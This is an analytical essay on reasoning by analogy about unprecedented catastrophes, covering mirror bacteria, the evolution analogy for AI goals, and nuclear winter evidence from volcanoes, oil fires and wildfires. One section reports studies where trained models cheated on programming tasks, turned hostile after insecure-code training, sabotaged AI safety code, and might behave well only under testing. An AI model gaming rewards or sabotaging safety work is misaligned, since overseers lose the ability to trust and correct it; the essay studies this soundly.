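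### Would mirror bacteria spread?

The tens rule does not help predict whether mirror bacteria would spread. The introduced species it is based on escaped some enemies but met new ones, and they could usually eat the local food. A mirror bacterium would escape most of its enemies, perhaps including all viruses, but would be unable to use much of the food. Both differences are larger than in any recorded invasion, and having fewer enemies would help it spread while having less food would hinder it.

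A mathematical model can represent both. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, built several. In one of the simplest, microbes that make their own food compete for a scarce nutrient such as phosphorus. The ordinary strain multiplies until it has reduced the nutrient to the level at which its births just balance its deaths. A few mirror cells then arrive and can increase only if they do better than break even at that level, which requires:

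(mirror uptake rate / mirror death rate) > (ordinary uptake rate / ordinary death rate)

If the mirror cells take up the nutrient half as well, they succeed only if they also die less than half as fast.

The result therefore depends on what kills microbes. If the cause of death has nothing to do with handedness, as when water washes cells away, the mirror cells lose. The first version of *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, in May 2026, concluded that mirror organisms were "highly unlikely" to establish themselves widely. The June abstract said only that they might face severe limitations.

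In July, six scientists who had signed the warning or co-written its technical report replied in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They welcomed the models but said that the conclusions did not match them. When the models included predators that ate only ordinary microbes, mirror bacteria could often invade. Pla-Mauri and colleagues had treated strong predation as a special case, but Agashe and colleagues answered that viruses, predators and immune defences often cause most microbial deaths in surface waters, living soils and animal bodies.

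Agashe and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the disputed conclusion holds only in environments where few deaths depend on handedness. Research on introduced species also gives them some support. The review by Jeschke and colleagues found better support for the idea that invaders do well because they have escaped their enemies than for the idea that a diverse community keeps invaders out. The reply shows that researchers need to measure causes of death in particular environments, which they can do without making a mirror bacterium, but it does not show that mirror bacteria would spread everywhere.

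Both sides have also drawn conclusions from whether mirror life already exists. Imperiale and Casadevall suggest that if it exists undetected among the many microbes that nobody can grow in a laboratory, the biosphere may be able to cope with it and the risk may be lower. Pla-Mauri and colleagues took its apparent absence as a sign that it could not persist. Its presence and its absence can't both be reassuring, because if finding mirror life would make it seem less dangerous, failing to find it must make it seem at least slightly more dangerous, unless the search was too poor to tell us anything. Agashe and colleagues explain the absence more simply, by arguing that ordinary life had no way to evolve into mirror life.

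### Alternating current as a counter-analogy

Zhu's main objection is that restrictions on basic research would be premature. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He writes that it would also have been premature to ban alternating current long before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning long before it produced insulin.

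These comparisons leave out irreversibility, which is what worries the signatories. Nobody could recall a bacterium that had spread through the soil as engineers could switch off a dangerous power line. The history of cloning doesn't clearly favour Zhu either. In 1974 biologists called for a voluntary pause on some gene-splicing experiments, and the next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. Insulin made by engineered bacteria still went on sale in 1982. The case is evidence against a permanent early ban, but it also shows that a short pause need not stop a useful technology.

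The two sides disagree less than their analogies suggest. Zhu supports preventing the creation of organisms that could endanger health or the environment, and Adamala and colleagues want most research on mirror molecules to continue. They differ over when to restrict work on the larger components. Zhu would make the first assembly of an ordinary cell from biological parts a checkpoint, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build and there would still be time to regulate it. This assumes that moving from an ordinary cell to a mirror one would be slow. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. At a US National Academies workshop, one speaker called for research to narrow the gap between experts' assessments of the risk, which is more likely to help than another historical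 analogy.

### Human evolution and the goals of AI

The comparison between human evolution and AI training is less close than the other two, because it goes from living things to software. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more descendants, yet it produced people who do not aim to have as many descendants as possible. If they did, few couples would use contraception and men would compete to donate to sperm banks. People want food, sex, friendship and status, which usually led to children in the distant past.

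Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters so that it scores better on some measure. Those who compare this process to evolution argue that a model may acquire aims that coincided with high scores during training but lead to other results later. Human evolution shows that selecting for a result can produce an intelligent agent that does not pursue that result, but it does not show how often this happens.

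In 2022, the researcher Nate Soares used evolution to support a further claim, the "sharp left turn". Human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Soares expected an AI's abilities to leap ahead similarly at some point, while the good behaviour it had learned in training failed to keep up.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejected the comparison because evolution and AI training retain learning differently. An animal learns a great deal during its life, but in Pope's account nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, while genes change only slightly from one generation to the next. Human abilities grew rapidly once people began to pass on knowledge through culture. AI training doesn't have this limit, because what a model learns in training stays in the model. Pope argued that developers could reproduce the human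 leap for the same reasons only if they built a second learning process inside the first, made it billions of times more powerful and let it run without supervision.

Pope also thought that the comparison misdescribed how people acquire their goals. In the usual version, evolution "trained" humans in the ancestral environment, and they then behaved unexpectedly in the modern one. But the brain of a modern person who loves ice cream learned in a world that had ice cream, not on the savannah. Pope treated ancient and modern humans as separate training runs, and regarded learning within a lifetime as the closer match to training an AI. Matthew Barnett cited this argument in his general case against AI risk analogies.

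The closer match gives mixed results. Brains learn partly from internal reward signals, but few people want to stimulate those signals directly for the rest of their lives. They come to care about their children, their work or their football team. So a process driven by reward can produce goals other than reward, consistent with the warning about AI. But parents often pass on much of what they value. It is unknown how far they could do so with a mind such as an AI's, which would lack a human child's inherited tendencies.

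Critics also questioned Pope's biology, arguing that animals pass on more than genes, for example when parents teach their young or leave them an altered environment, as beavers do with dams. If so, less learning was lost at death than Pope supposed, and ending that loss explains less of the human leap.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, made a more general objection. Pope had concluded that, because culture explained the human leap, nobody should cite evolution as evidence about AI progress. Mowshowitz replied that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because people often understand the mechanism in a past case and it seldom applies directly to the new one. Pope answered, in the same source, with an imaginary carmaker called EVO-Inc that fits landmines as hubcaps. He argued that if the causes of its strange behaviour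 are completely different from anything that influences other carmakers, its results are no evidence about them, however similar the companies look.

Pope is right about EVO-Inc, and if his account of human culture is correct, he has found a critical difference that defeats the argument for a sudden leap in AI abilities. But this difference does not defeat the claim about goals that people also draw from evolution. That claim depends on whether the training process can reliably produce the intended aim rather than something that merely accompanies it, not on why human abilities grew so fast.

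Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have given them a desire for it. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "honest" or "helpful" from an enormous amount of text before developers train it to behave that way. Developers can also test a model and retrain it. Researchers can investigate whether these advantages are enough by studying AI systems directly.

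### Direct evidence from trained AI systems

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave a simple demonstration. They trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned a behaviour that coincided with success in training, and it kept doing it skilfully when it no longer led to success. The evolution analogy was supposed to make this pattern believable, and the experiment shows it in a system that anyone can inspect.

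Later experiments used language models. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In a comparison run, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model did not develop the wider bad behaviour. The code was equally flawed in both runs, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change.

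In a November 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods earned high scores. The model learned to cheat, and its bad behaviour spread to other situations. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour mostly didn't spread.

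Nobody would have predicted that last result from human evolution, because nothing in evolution corresponds to an explanation that changes what an animal learns from a reward. Learning within a lifetime is a better match, as Pope argued. For example, a child who bluffs in a card game, where the rules allow it, does not usually become a liar. But the experiment is better evidence than this analogy, and it also gives developers something to try.

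Experiments on AI systems have now shown that training can produce unintended aims, so the evolution analogy is no longer needed for that. The experiments are less informative about how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose the flawed code and supplied the instructions for cheating. Developers could estimate that rate by examining many models they had trained in the usual way.

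People still have to argue by analogy from today's models to AI systems much more capable than those in the experiments. Today's models have far more in common with such systems than human evolution does, including the training methods and much of the data. One possible critical difference is that a more capable model may be better at recognising when researchers are testing it. If it behaved well only during tests, the results would be misleading.

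## Smaller events as evidence for larger ones: the case of nuclear winter

Experiments on today's AI models are smaller, safer versions of what people fear from more capable ones. Atmospheric scientists have relied on smaller events for more than forty years to study nuclear winter, the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool the whole Earth and ruin harvests. Nobody has fought a war that would test it. But the hypothesis is a chain of physical steps, and scientists can look for past events that resemble each one:

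1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire.
2. The fires produce a large amount of soot, the black carbon in smoke.
3. The heat of the fires carries the soot to the top of the troposphere, the layer of the atmosphere where weather happens, or into the stratosphere above it.
4. Sunlight warms the soot, which warms the air around it and rises further. Rain does not form at that height, so the soot stays up for years.
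5. Less sunlight reaches the ground, which cools.
6. Crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

Five scientists, including Carl Sagan, published the best-known early study of nuclear winter in *Science* in December 1983. It assumed a war between the superpowers that released about 225 million tonnes of smoke, some 70 million of them soot. Since 2007 many studies have considered a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Mills and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* that such a war could produce about 5 million tonnes of soot.

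The idea of testing the steps separately is nearly as old as the nuclear winter hypothesis. In 1985 a National Academies committee wrote that, without observations of the atmosphere after a nuclear war, scientists would have to use "partial analogs".

### Volcanoes and the cooling

The Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in April 1815. The following year became known in Europe and North America as the "year without a summer", with frosts in the growing season and failed harvests. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) used the famine after Tambora to illustrate the results of a 2007 study by Alan Robock's group at Rutgers University. In Robock's simulations, a war between India and Pakistan shortened the growing season by up to 20 days across much of the northern hemisphere in the first year.

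Tambora is evidence for steps 5 and 6. Large eruptions put sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turns into sulphate particles that reflect sunlight. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how satellites have since tracked many eruptions, including fairly small ones, and shown that they cool the climate. The evidence for step 5 is therefore strong. Step 6 is less certain, because countries can now move food to places where the harvest has failed much more easily than they could in 1816, but a nuclear war might destroy that trade.

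Eruptions provide no evidence about steps 1 to 3, because volcanoes lift gas without a city fire. They are also a poor guide to step 4, because sulphate mainly reflects sunlight, while soot absorbs it, warms up and rises. Scientists measure how long particles last by the e-folding time, in which the amount falls to about 37% of its starting value. This is about two years for volcanic particles from the tropics, while Mills and colleagues calculated 8.7 years for soot. After five years, about 8% of the volcanic particles would remain, compared with 56% of the soot.

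The objection that soot is not sulphate is correct, but the difference makes the warning more serious if the soot reaches the stratosphere. However, the 8.7-year figure came from a model, and observations of eruptions cannot confirm it.

### The Kuwait forecast

In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, scientists discussed what would happen if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan suggested that the smoke "might get so high as to disrupt agriculture in much of South Asia". According to Discover magazine (1992), Sagan, the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco and the chemist Paul Crutzen all based their forecasts on nuclear winter, so they were using a modelled war as an analogy for a fire that was about to happen.

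Others disagreed at the time. The physicist S. Fred Singer debated Sagan on the television programme *Nightline*. Johnston (1991) called the talk of global effects "more sensationalism than science" in *On predictions of nuclear winter from Kuwaiti oil well fires*, a newspaper article that appeared before most of the fires began.

Retreating Iraqi troops ignited 610 wells, storage tanks and refineries. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reported measurements from two aircraft that flew through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June 1991. The fires were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil and releasing about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, roughly a twentieth of the soot in some worst-case predictions. At that rate, the fires would have needed about four years to release 5 million tonnes.

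The aircraft never found smoke above about 6 km, while the stratosphere over the region began at about 13 km. The fires were too weak to push smoke through layers of stable air near the ground. The midday sun heated the smoke at a rate of about 25°C a day, but this made it rise only slightly, and it stayed low enough for clouds and rain to remove it within days. According to Discover, the forecasters had expected 75 to 90% of the smoke to stay in the air, partly because oil and water don't mix. But the smoke particles collected water well.

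Smoke from the 1991 Kuwait oil fires did cool the area beneath it. Only about 10% of the sunlight got through the thickest smoke. In Bahrain, about 400 km from Kuwait, the average temperature that May was about 4°C below normal, making it the coldest May in 35 years. Sagan later conceded in *The Demon-Haunted World* that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and that "Asia was spared".

### Did Kuwait refute nuclear winter?

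Some critics thought the Kuwait oil fires were evidence against nuclear winter. American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) calls the fires a "real-world experiment" that tested Sagan's model. In an article for the Independent Institute, Singer called the nuclear winter hypothesis "politics disguised as science" and pointed out that the Kuwait smoke had rained out after a few days.

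This is an argument by analogy, with the oil fires as the source and burning cities as the target. The four-step check starts with whatever kept the effects of the smoke small:

| What kept the Kuwait smoke low and short-lived | Burning cities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of separate fires, too weak to push smoke through stable air | Fires over several square kilometres may merge into one powerful column | Critical difference if they merge |
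| Dry air | Moist air releases heat as its water condenses, which can lift smoke several kilometres higher | Critical difference in humid places |
| Particles that collected water | Depends on what burns and how the smoke ages | Unknown |
| Little soot for each tonne of oil | Depends on what burns | Unknown |

The Kuwait oil fires do not show that smoke from burning cities would stay low. Stable air was the main obstacle to the smoke rising in Kuwait, but when Redfern and colleagues simulated fires covering large areas in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), the stability of the air near the ground had only a limited effect on how high the smoke went.

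The fire expert R. D. Small reached different conclusions about nuclear war and the Kuwait oil fires without contradicting himself. In 1989 he estimated that an attack on 4,300 targets in the United States would produce 37 million tonnes of smoke. In 1991 he correctly predicted in *Nature* that smoke from the Kuwait fires would not rise very high. Sagan applied conclusions about city fires to oil wells without allowing enough for the difference in heat, and the later critics ignored the same difference when they reasoned from oil wells back to cities.

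Smoke from the Kuwait fires did not reach the stratosphere, and defenders of nuclear winter must count this at least slightly against their theory. If the smoke had reached it, they would rightly have treated that as powerful evidence in their favor, since even weak fires would have been enough. Suppose the Kuwait fires had a 90% chance of failing to lift smoke that high if city fires can do so, and were certain to fail if city fires can't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, which would lower the probability that city fires can do so from 50% to about 47%. These numbers are invented, but a result that nearly everyone should have expected cannot change the probability much.

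The measurements were more useful for correcting one number in the hypothesis. Calculations published in 1990 had assumed that 3 to 10% of burning petroleum turns into soot, with an average of 6%, and that petroleum would supply about a third of the soot from a nuclear war. Hobbs and Radke measured less than 1% in the combined smoke from the wells. They thought pools of burning oil would better represent the fires in a war, and two such pools gave 1.6% and 2.8%. If the average of those two held generally, the estimate of total soot from a war would fall by only about a fifth.

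### Wildfire smoke that rose

On 12 August 2017, wildfires in British Columbia and the neighbouring Pacific Northwest created a huge thunderstorm that carried smoke about 12 km high. Satellites tracked the smoke as it rose to 23 km over the next two months, and could still detect it after more than eight months. Yu, Toon and colleagues matched these observations with a climate model in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (2019). The model fit best when it assumed 300,000 tonnes of smoke, 2% of it soot. Modelled smoke with 1% soot rose to only 18 km, while smoke with 5% soot reached 25 km.

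Researchers predicted in the 1980s that sunlight would lift soot like this. Brian Toon, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, said in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that no one had observed it before. The confirmation is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Yu and colleagues chose the proportion of soot that made the model match the observed rise. But their choice was constrained, since researchers had measured a similar proportion in smoke from a Californian wildfire in 2013.

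The Australian fires of 2019–20 were larger. Satellites tracked their smoke as it rose from 14 km to 30 km between January and March 2020, and some of it reached 35 km. Three teams using different instruments and methods estimated the amount of smoke that entered the stratosphere at about 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 million tonnes.

| | Material | Greatest height | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1991 | 3,400 tonnes of soot a day | about 6 km | days |
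| British Columbia, 2017 | 300,000 tonnes of smoke, including 6,000 of soot | 23 km | e-folding time of about 150 days |
| Australia, 2019–20 | 0.4 to 2.1 million tonnes of smoke, about 2% soot | 35 km | rose from January to March |
| War between India and Pakistan, in models | 5 million tonnes of soot | 50 km or more | e-folding time of 8.7 years |

The wildfires restore much of the support that step 4 lost because of the Kuwait fires. They show that sunlight can lift smoke if something else first carries it high enough. They also support step 3, because they show that a wildfire with a moving front can send smoke into the stratosphere. Scientists had often assumed that only a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, could do this. The wildfires also provide some direct evidence for step 5. Measurements from a research aircraft indicated that wildfire smoke in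 the stratosphere had a net cooling effect in 2017, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA 2023).

However, the wildfires cannot show how much soot a burning city would produce. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* (2019) claimed in its headline that the 2017 study "Confirms Dire Climate Risk From Even a 'Small' Nuclear War". In the article, Yu argues that city smoke would contain far more soot than wildfire smoke. If it did, it would rise faster and higher, but the claim about soot content is disputed, and a forest fire cannot test it. The standard scenario also involves 5 million tonnes of soot, more than 800 times the amount that entered the stratosphere in 2017.

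Smoke from the 2017 fire had a 40% shorter lifetime in the stratosphere than a standard model predicted, apparently because chemical reactions destroyed the organic material that made up 98% of it. Yet the organic material lasted much longer than most nuclear winter studies had assumed when they left it out. Toon said that the cooling after a nuclear war might be somewhat shorter than models had predicted.

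The Australian fires give a rough idea of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies committee estimated that they produced 7.5 million tonnes of particles at the surface, plus or minus 5 million. For the amount that reached the stratosphere, it used the average of the three estimates, 1.1 million tonnes. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 15%. The committee's calculation, which accounted for the uncertainties, gave an average of 28%, plus or minus 27 percentage points, so the true share could be close to nothing or more than half.

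### How much soot would a city make?

The best precedents for steps 1 to 3 are the city fires of the Second World War. Incendiary bombs caused a firestorm in Hamburg in July 1943, and a later estimate put the top of its smoke at 9 to 12 km, close to the height from which wildfire smoke has risen by itself. But nobody measured the soot. A nuclear explosion over a city doesn't always cause a firestorm. The atomic bomb caused one in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki, where the fire covered only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills shielded some buildings and there was less to burn. The National Academies committee warned that wartime fires may be poor analogues for fires today, because building materials, furniture and fire safety standards have changed.

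Without measurements, researchers calculate the soot by multiplying four quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned

Hiroshima is a useful test of the standard scenario. Its firestorm covered about 11.65 square kilometres and had an estimated 39 kg of fuel per square metre, or about 450,000 tonnes. Toon and colleagues have assumed that each kilogram of fuel in a burning city produces 20 grams of soot. If all the fuel burned, it would produce about 9,000 tonnes of soot, and a hundred such fires would produce 0.9 million tonnes. To reach 5 million tonnes, the cities would need about 215 kg of fuel per square metre, more than even the highest estimate for Hamburg.

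That much fuel is not absurd for the crowded centre of a South Asian city. In 2007 Toon and colleagues estimated 11 tonnes of fuel per person, so a density of about 20,000 people per square kilometre would be enough. But they based that estimate on the developed world and noted that it would need adjusting for other regions. People in a crowded district of Karachi may well have less burnable material each than people in an American suburb. The 20 grams is also high compared with available measurements. A review of burning buildings recommended 7.7 grams, and forest fires produce about half a gram.

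Given these doubts, 5 million tonnes looks more like a high estimate than a central one for a war fought with a hundred small bombs. A war with more or larger bombs could still exceed it.

### Los Alamos and Rutgers

The best-known challenge to the India–Pakistan studies came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the same hundred explosions, but modelled the fire and its smoke instead of assuming how high the soot would rise. They found that most of the soot stayed in the lower atmosphere, where rain soon removes it, and concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, attributes the disagreement to differences in how the two groups treat the source of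 the soot and the kind of fire.

Their climate models are not the main problem, since Reisner and colleagues got cooling similar to that in the earlier studies when they placed 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of about 9 to 13 km. The Los Alamos fires produced a similar amount of soot, 3.7 million tonnes, but only because Reisner and colleagues assumed, as an upper limit, that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot. Toon's group assumed that 2% of the fuel did, so its cities must burn dozens of times as much fuel. The Los Alamos simulation was therefore a worst case for soot production but not for smoke height, because a fire with less fuel releases less heat and lifts its smoke less far.

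Robock and Toon objected that Los Alamos had modelled a suburb rather than a dense city, had run the fire for only 40 minutes, and had left out the heat that moist air releases as its water condenses. The wartime fire in Hamburg supports the objection about time, because it did not peak until two or three hours after the bombing. The National Academies committee, however, pointed out that many climate studies assume a mass fire after every explosion, which it considered unlikely. Collapsed concrete, for example, can smother the fuel beneath it.

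A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got both kinds of result. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues found a negligible effect on climate when weak fires sent smoke up only 2 to 4 km, and a larger effect when more intense fires carried more smoke into the upper troposphere. Intensity depended partly on the amount of fuel, so the dispute is again about how much fuel the cities contain.

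Reisner and colleagues also cited analogues as support, noting that large forest fires and volcanic eruptions have had only limited long-term effects on climate. This support is weak because the eruptions contained no significant soot, which rises when sunlight heats it, and the forest fires put less than a hundredth of the disputed amount into the stratosphere. Both sides would expect so little soot to have a small effect.

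### What the National Academies concluded in 2025

The US Congress asked for an independent review in 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no probability of a nuclear winter. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that the studies the committee reviewed largely agree that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the Earth substantially, but disagree about whether that much soot would get there. The committee found that the uncertainties were relatively greater about the fires and their emissions, near the beginning of the causal chain, and about the effects on food and society, at the end.

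Ross stresses that the disagreement tends to divide scientists by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies have usually found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have usually questioned them. Ross thinks neither side is politically neutral. That is a reason to have outsiders check the assumptions about fuel and soot, but it does not show which assumptions are right. The Livermore results also do not fully support either side. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

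Researchers continue to study the later steps by assuming the earlier ones. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional deaths from skin cancer, because damage to the ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light through. The calculation assumes that 5 million tonnes of soot are already in the air. The estimate is useful if that amount is right, but it is not evidence that a war would produce that much soot.

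### Finding the step that has no analogue

Researchers can use the same method for other unprecedented catastrophes. They split the event into steps, look for a past event in which each step's mechanism operated, and identify the step that has no precedent. For nuclear winter, that step is the release of soot from modern cities after nuclear explosions, and the unknown is how much would rise high into the atmosphere.

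The gap in knowledge about the soot limits how much evidence about the other steps can change the probability of nuclear winter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that enough soot gets high into the atmosphere, a 95% chance that it then rises and stays up, and a 95% chance that it then cools the ground severely. The chance of all three is about 27%. Even perfect knowledge of the last two steps could raise it only to 30%, while better knowledge of the soot could take it close to zero or up to 90%. Another well-observed wildfire would therefore make a warning about nuclear winter sound better supported without changing the probability of nuclear winter much.

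Describing a step without amounts can make it seem to have more precedent than it does. Fires have sent smoke into the stratosphere several times, but there is no precedent for a hundred burning cities sending 5 million tonnes of soot there. It helps to state an amount for each step and to check that the result of one step is enough to start the next. In the 1991 Kuwait oil fires, sunlight heated the smoke as predicted, but the smoke started too low for the heating to lift it into the stratosphere.

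How much soot a burning city would produce is one of the easier gaps to fill, because buildings, vehicles and whole neighbourhoods burn by accident every year. The committee recommended that researchers work with firefighting agencies to measure the smoke from fires in cities and suburbs. Those measurements could settle whether 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel is a reasonable figure, but they would not show how high the smoke from a nuclear attack would rise.

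## Whether danger is easier to support by analogy than safety

People who warned of nuclear winter cited the famine after Tambora, while doubters cited the Kuwait oil fires. According to the asymmetry thesis, the Kuwait comparison could never have supported the doubters' conclusion, though it seems fair to judge both comparisons by the same check.

The strongest form of the thesis holds that a past disaster can be evidence that something new is dangerous, but that no number of past cases that turned out well can be evidence that it is safe. The reason is that the new thing might do harm in a way the earlier cases did not test. On this view, the Kuwait fires could not have been evidence against nuclear winter even if they had closely resembled burning cities.

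Nobody seems to have defended the general thesis that danger is easier to support by analogy than safety, although parts of it are common in medicine and computer security. The nearest statement is about the side effects of drugs. In *When I use a word . . . Austin Bradford Hill’s viewpoints*, the clinical pharmacologist Aronson (2018) wrote that similar harm from similar drugs is strong evidence against a suspect drug, while the lack of such a precedent is "unhelpful". Aronson's example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused babies to be born with missing or very short limbs, a condition called phocomelia. Nobody has reliably linked any other drug to phocomelia, but that is not evidence that thalidomide doesn't cause it.

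This remark is narrower than the thesis because it concerns only missing precedents for harm. Someone arguing for safety usually has more evidence than that, such as a similar drug that many patients took without ill effects. The remark is also slightly too strong, because a failed search for precedents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that 30% of the drugs that cause some birth defect have a chemical relative already known to cause it, compared with 3% of the drugs that don't. Finding such a relative has a likelihood ratio of 10 and would raise a prior probability of 10% to 53%. Finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.97, or 0.72, and would lower the same prior to about 7%, a change that a doctor might well call unhelpful.

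### One open route is enough

The best argument for the thesis is about logical form. The claim that something could do serious harm is true if there is a single way for that to happen, while the claim that it could not is true only if every way is closed, including any that nobody has thought of. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said much the same about software when he wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. An analogy usually concerns one way that harm could happen, so it seems able to support the claim of danger but not the claim of safety.

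Suppose a new organism could cause a disaster by ten routes, and each route is 95% likely to be closed. If the routes are independent, the probability that all of them are closed is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If ten routes are independent and each has a 5% chance of being open, there is a 40% chance that at least one is open, even though each looks reassuring when examined alone. If the routes are either all open or all closed, that chance is only 5%. This might happen if every route depended on whether the organism could survive outdoors. Other kinds of dependence can give any figure from 5% to 50%. The highest figure applies if no two routes are ever open together, because the ten 5% chances then add up.

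Starting from the independent case, an analogy about one route could make these differences:

| What the analogy establishes | Probability that every route is closed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| One route is certainly closed | 63% |
| One route is certainly open | 0% |

A perfect reassuring analogy adds three percentage points, while a perfect alarming one settles the matter. This is the asymmetry at its most convincing.

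The objection that harm might come by a route nobody has thought of loses much of its force if the reassuring analogy concerns a barrier that all the routes share. A crop that dies without a farmer's care will not overrun the countryside, however many ways its seeds can leave the field, so nobody needs a list of those ways. The British trials tested a barrier of this kind and found engineered crops no more invasive than ordinary ones. That result is good evidence about similar crops, and it supports at least some claim of safety.

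The burden of proof also reverses within a single route to catastrophe, where the person who warns has to support every step and the person who doubts needs only one that fails. A nuclear winter, for example, would be prevented by a failure at any step in its chain. If a route has ten independent steps that are each 95% likely to happen, the whole sequence has a probability of only about 60%.

Most unprecedented catastrophes could happen by several routes, each with several steps. If there are ten independent routes, each with five steps that are 50% likely, then each route has about a 3% chance of ending in disaster, and the chance that at least one does is about 27%. Whether danger or safety is easier to argue for depends on how many routes there are, how long they are and what they have in common.

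### What a mistake would cost

Another argument for the asymmetry thesis starts from the harm a wrong answer would do. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

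Rudner also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted before they set off the first atomic bomb. He thought it would be most interesting of all to learn whether they had consciously asked themselves the question in that form.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas develops the argument by distinguishing false positives, which are warnings of something that isn't there, from false negatives, which are failures to notice something that is. Emergency rooms try hard not to send home anyone who is having a heart attack, so they admit many people who turn out to be fine. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

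Douglas argues that scientists face the same choice even when they record data. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Some slides were hard to classify. A scientist who calls too few of them cancerous will make dioxin look less dangerous and encourage weak regulation, while one who calls too many cancerous will encourage unnecessary regulation. According to Douglas, an industry-sponsored re-examination made dioxin look less potent, and officials in Maine used it to weaken the state's water-quality standards.

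For an unprecedented catastrophe, missing a real danger is far worse than raising a false alarm. If biologists wrongly decide that a mirror bacterium is safe, nobody may be able to undo the result, whereas wrongly deciding that it is dangerous means losing some useful research. It therefore seems reasonable to take a warning seriously based on a fairly weak analogy, but to require much more than an analogy before accepting a reassurance.

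But both of Rudner's everyday examples are claims that something is all right, one that the poison is not present in a lethal amount and the other that the buckles are not defective. Rudner demands more evidence for the claim about poison because more is at stake, so his argument does not show that claims of safety always need more evidence than claims of danger.

### Slighter evidence after thalidomide

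Medical researchers have long treated a harmful precedent as a reason to act sooner. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave a lecture on how to tell whether something in the environment causes a disease or merely accompanies it. He listed nine things to consider, the last of which was analogy, and gave it only two sentences. He wrote that doctors who had seen the effects of thalidomide and of rubella, a viral infection that can damage a baby if the mother catches it during pregnancy, would surely accept "slighter but similar evidence" against another drug or virus.

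Hill's use of analogy still requires someone to have noticed that women who took the drug had more babies with birth defects, but the precedent affects how much of this evidence is enough. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, reports that the epidemiologist Mervyn Susser took Hill's remark to mean that once researchers know one agent causes harm, the standard of evidence falls for another agent of the same class.

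Bayes' rule shows why this can be sensible. Suppose a set of hospital records is 20 times as likely if a new drug causes birth defects as if it doesn't. If the prior probability that the drug causes them is 1%, the records raise it to 17%. If doctors start at 10% because of thalidomide, the same records raise it to 69%.

This calculation doesn't favour danger, though. If pregnant women had taken fifty closely related drugs without harm, the prior probability of harm should be lower, and doctors should want stronger evidence before blaming the fifty-first. Hill mentions only the alarming case, perhaps because thalidomide was so recent.

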